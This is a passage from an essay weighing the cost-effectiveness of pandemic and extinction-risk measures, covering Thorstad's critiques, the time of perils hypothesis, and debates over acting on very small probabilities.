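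These are cautious choices, but the reduction of 0.1 percentage points is an assumption here too. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This illustrates the assumption but adds no evidence for it. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its benefits would still exceed its costs if their figure is somewhat too high, but not if it is ten times too high.

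Pandemic measures alone might not achieve a reduction that large. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, or about 0.1% a decade. A pathogen that killed 5 billion people would be less likely still. But Shulman and Thornley leave out smaller outbreaks and foreign lives, and counting either would add to the value of pandemic measures.

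They prefer this argument partly because the one from future generations "overshoots". If extinction would destroy 10¹⁶ life-years, a government should accept almost any hardship today to make it very slightly less likely, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long. They also think little would be lost by relying on the ordinary test, because most of the best ways to reduce extinction risk already pass it. One exception is a shelter where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. It would save hardly anyone alive today, so they think a government should fund it only if voters are willing to pay for it.

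### What surviving this century gains

David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises high estimates of biological risk, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but objects to how others add them up. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that preventing extinction from a pandemic saves the distant future only if nothing else destroys it. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in every century, it could expect to last about five centuries. Preventing extinction now would then save about 5 × 10¹² life-years, one two-thousandth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure.

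| Method | Original cost per life-year | With a 20% risk every century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 12.5 cents to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Hazardous research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Power laws | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad's table gives $1,000 at the top of the survey row, because it lists the lowest survey risk as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.)

For comparison, he cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000, or roughly $100 a life-year. None of the revised figures is that low. If the risk is only 1% a century, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries, and the power-law estimates range from $1,800 to $5,000.

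If the danger to humanity will stay high, each catastrophe prevented therefore gains less time before the next one. Thorstad presents this in *High Risk, Low Reward* as a general challenge to the usual view that great danger is a reason to value prevention more.

Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people to save. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and he cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the trend continues. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives come to about 2.4 × 10¹² life-years, roughly 4,000 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

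Thorstad's complaint about thin evidence applies to the extinction estimates too. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he notes that leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, put the chance of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 at between 1% and 3.3%, which he thinks is too high. Published estimates vary enormously. Williams lists a 0.17% estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus for the loss of more than 95% of humanity, which falls between the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures for extinction. Thorstad's critics answer that he cites only a handful of experts for the sceptical view, so he hasn't shown that most experts share it.

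None of these objections affects the first table. If a measure averts 850 expected deaths a year, those people gain the rest of their lives whether humanity lasts five centuries or 10,000.

### Could the danger pass?

Defenders of the extinction argument reply that the risk may not stay high. Humanity could be passing through a "time of perils", after which better technology or institutions make it much safer. A commenter on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 2)* thinks it is overconfident to rule out the risk falling to near zero within 200 years. The discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* includes a model in which research on safety technology lowers the risk exponentially, but the model assumes that the research would work fast enough.

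Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly lengthens humanity's expected future. A 1% chance of surviving for 10,000 centuries adds 100 centuries to that expectation, 20 times the five centuries in Thorstad's example. Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported, but he would have to put its probability well below 1% to justify ignoring it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that Thorstad's corrections are far too small to matter. By one estimate, the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, mostly far from Earth or in digital form, and that number is still enormous after being divided by a few thousand. This argument works only for someone willing to let such a future dominate the calculation, however unlikely it is.

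A different objection is that preventing extinction may not be uniquely valuable. In *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden argue that in standard population models a smaller disaster can also change how many people ever live. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and the population never made up the loss, every later generation would be smaller. Measures against ordinary pandemics would then have some of the long-term value that Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute only to preventing extinction.

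### Acting on very small chances

On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, a $250 billion health programme has between a one in 60 million and a one in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction. The power-law estimates put the chance between one in 2 million and one in 700,000. Even at those odds, each expected life-year costs $18 to $50, which is less than with bed nets. Suppose that bed nets could absorb the whole $250 billion at $5,000 a life, and that the health programme did nothing except reduce extinction risk. A government that maximised expected value would then fund the health programme, which would almost certainly save nobody, instead of bed nets that would save 50 million people.

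Some philosophers take examples like this to show that expected value is the wrong guide when chances are tiny. They would ignore probabilities below some threshold, or give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, adds that preventing extinction makes a long, miserable future more likely as well as a long, happy one. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might then value prevention at much less than its expected value.

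Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also creates problems. A government that ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would reject 1,000 separate measures that each had a one in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, although together they would have about a 0.5% chance. The decision would therefore depend on whether officials judged the measures one at a time or as a package.

Uncertainty about the probabilities can strengthen or weaken the case for spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about it usually raises the expected risk. If a model gives a one in a million chance, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in 90,000. But the programme's effect is just as uncertain. It might do nothing against the agent that matters, or make things worse by slowing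 useful research. A calculation that includes doubt about the risk but not about the programme will favour spending.

The argument about thresholds has little bearing on the safeguards in the 2025 survey. A reduction of 0.85 percentage points is a one in 118 chance of preventing an epidemic each year. If would-be attackers are 30 times rarer than the experts assumed, the chance falls to about one in 3,500, which is still much larger than the probabilities philosophers disagree about. Governments routinely spend money on risks of that size, and if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, even the smaller reduction would be worth about $6 billion a year.
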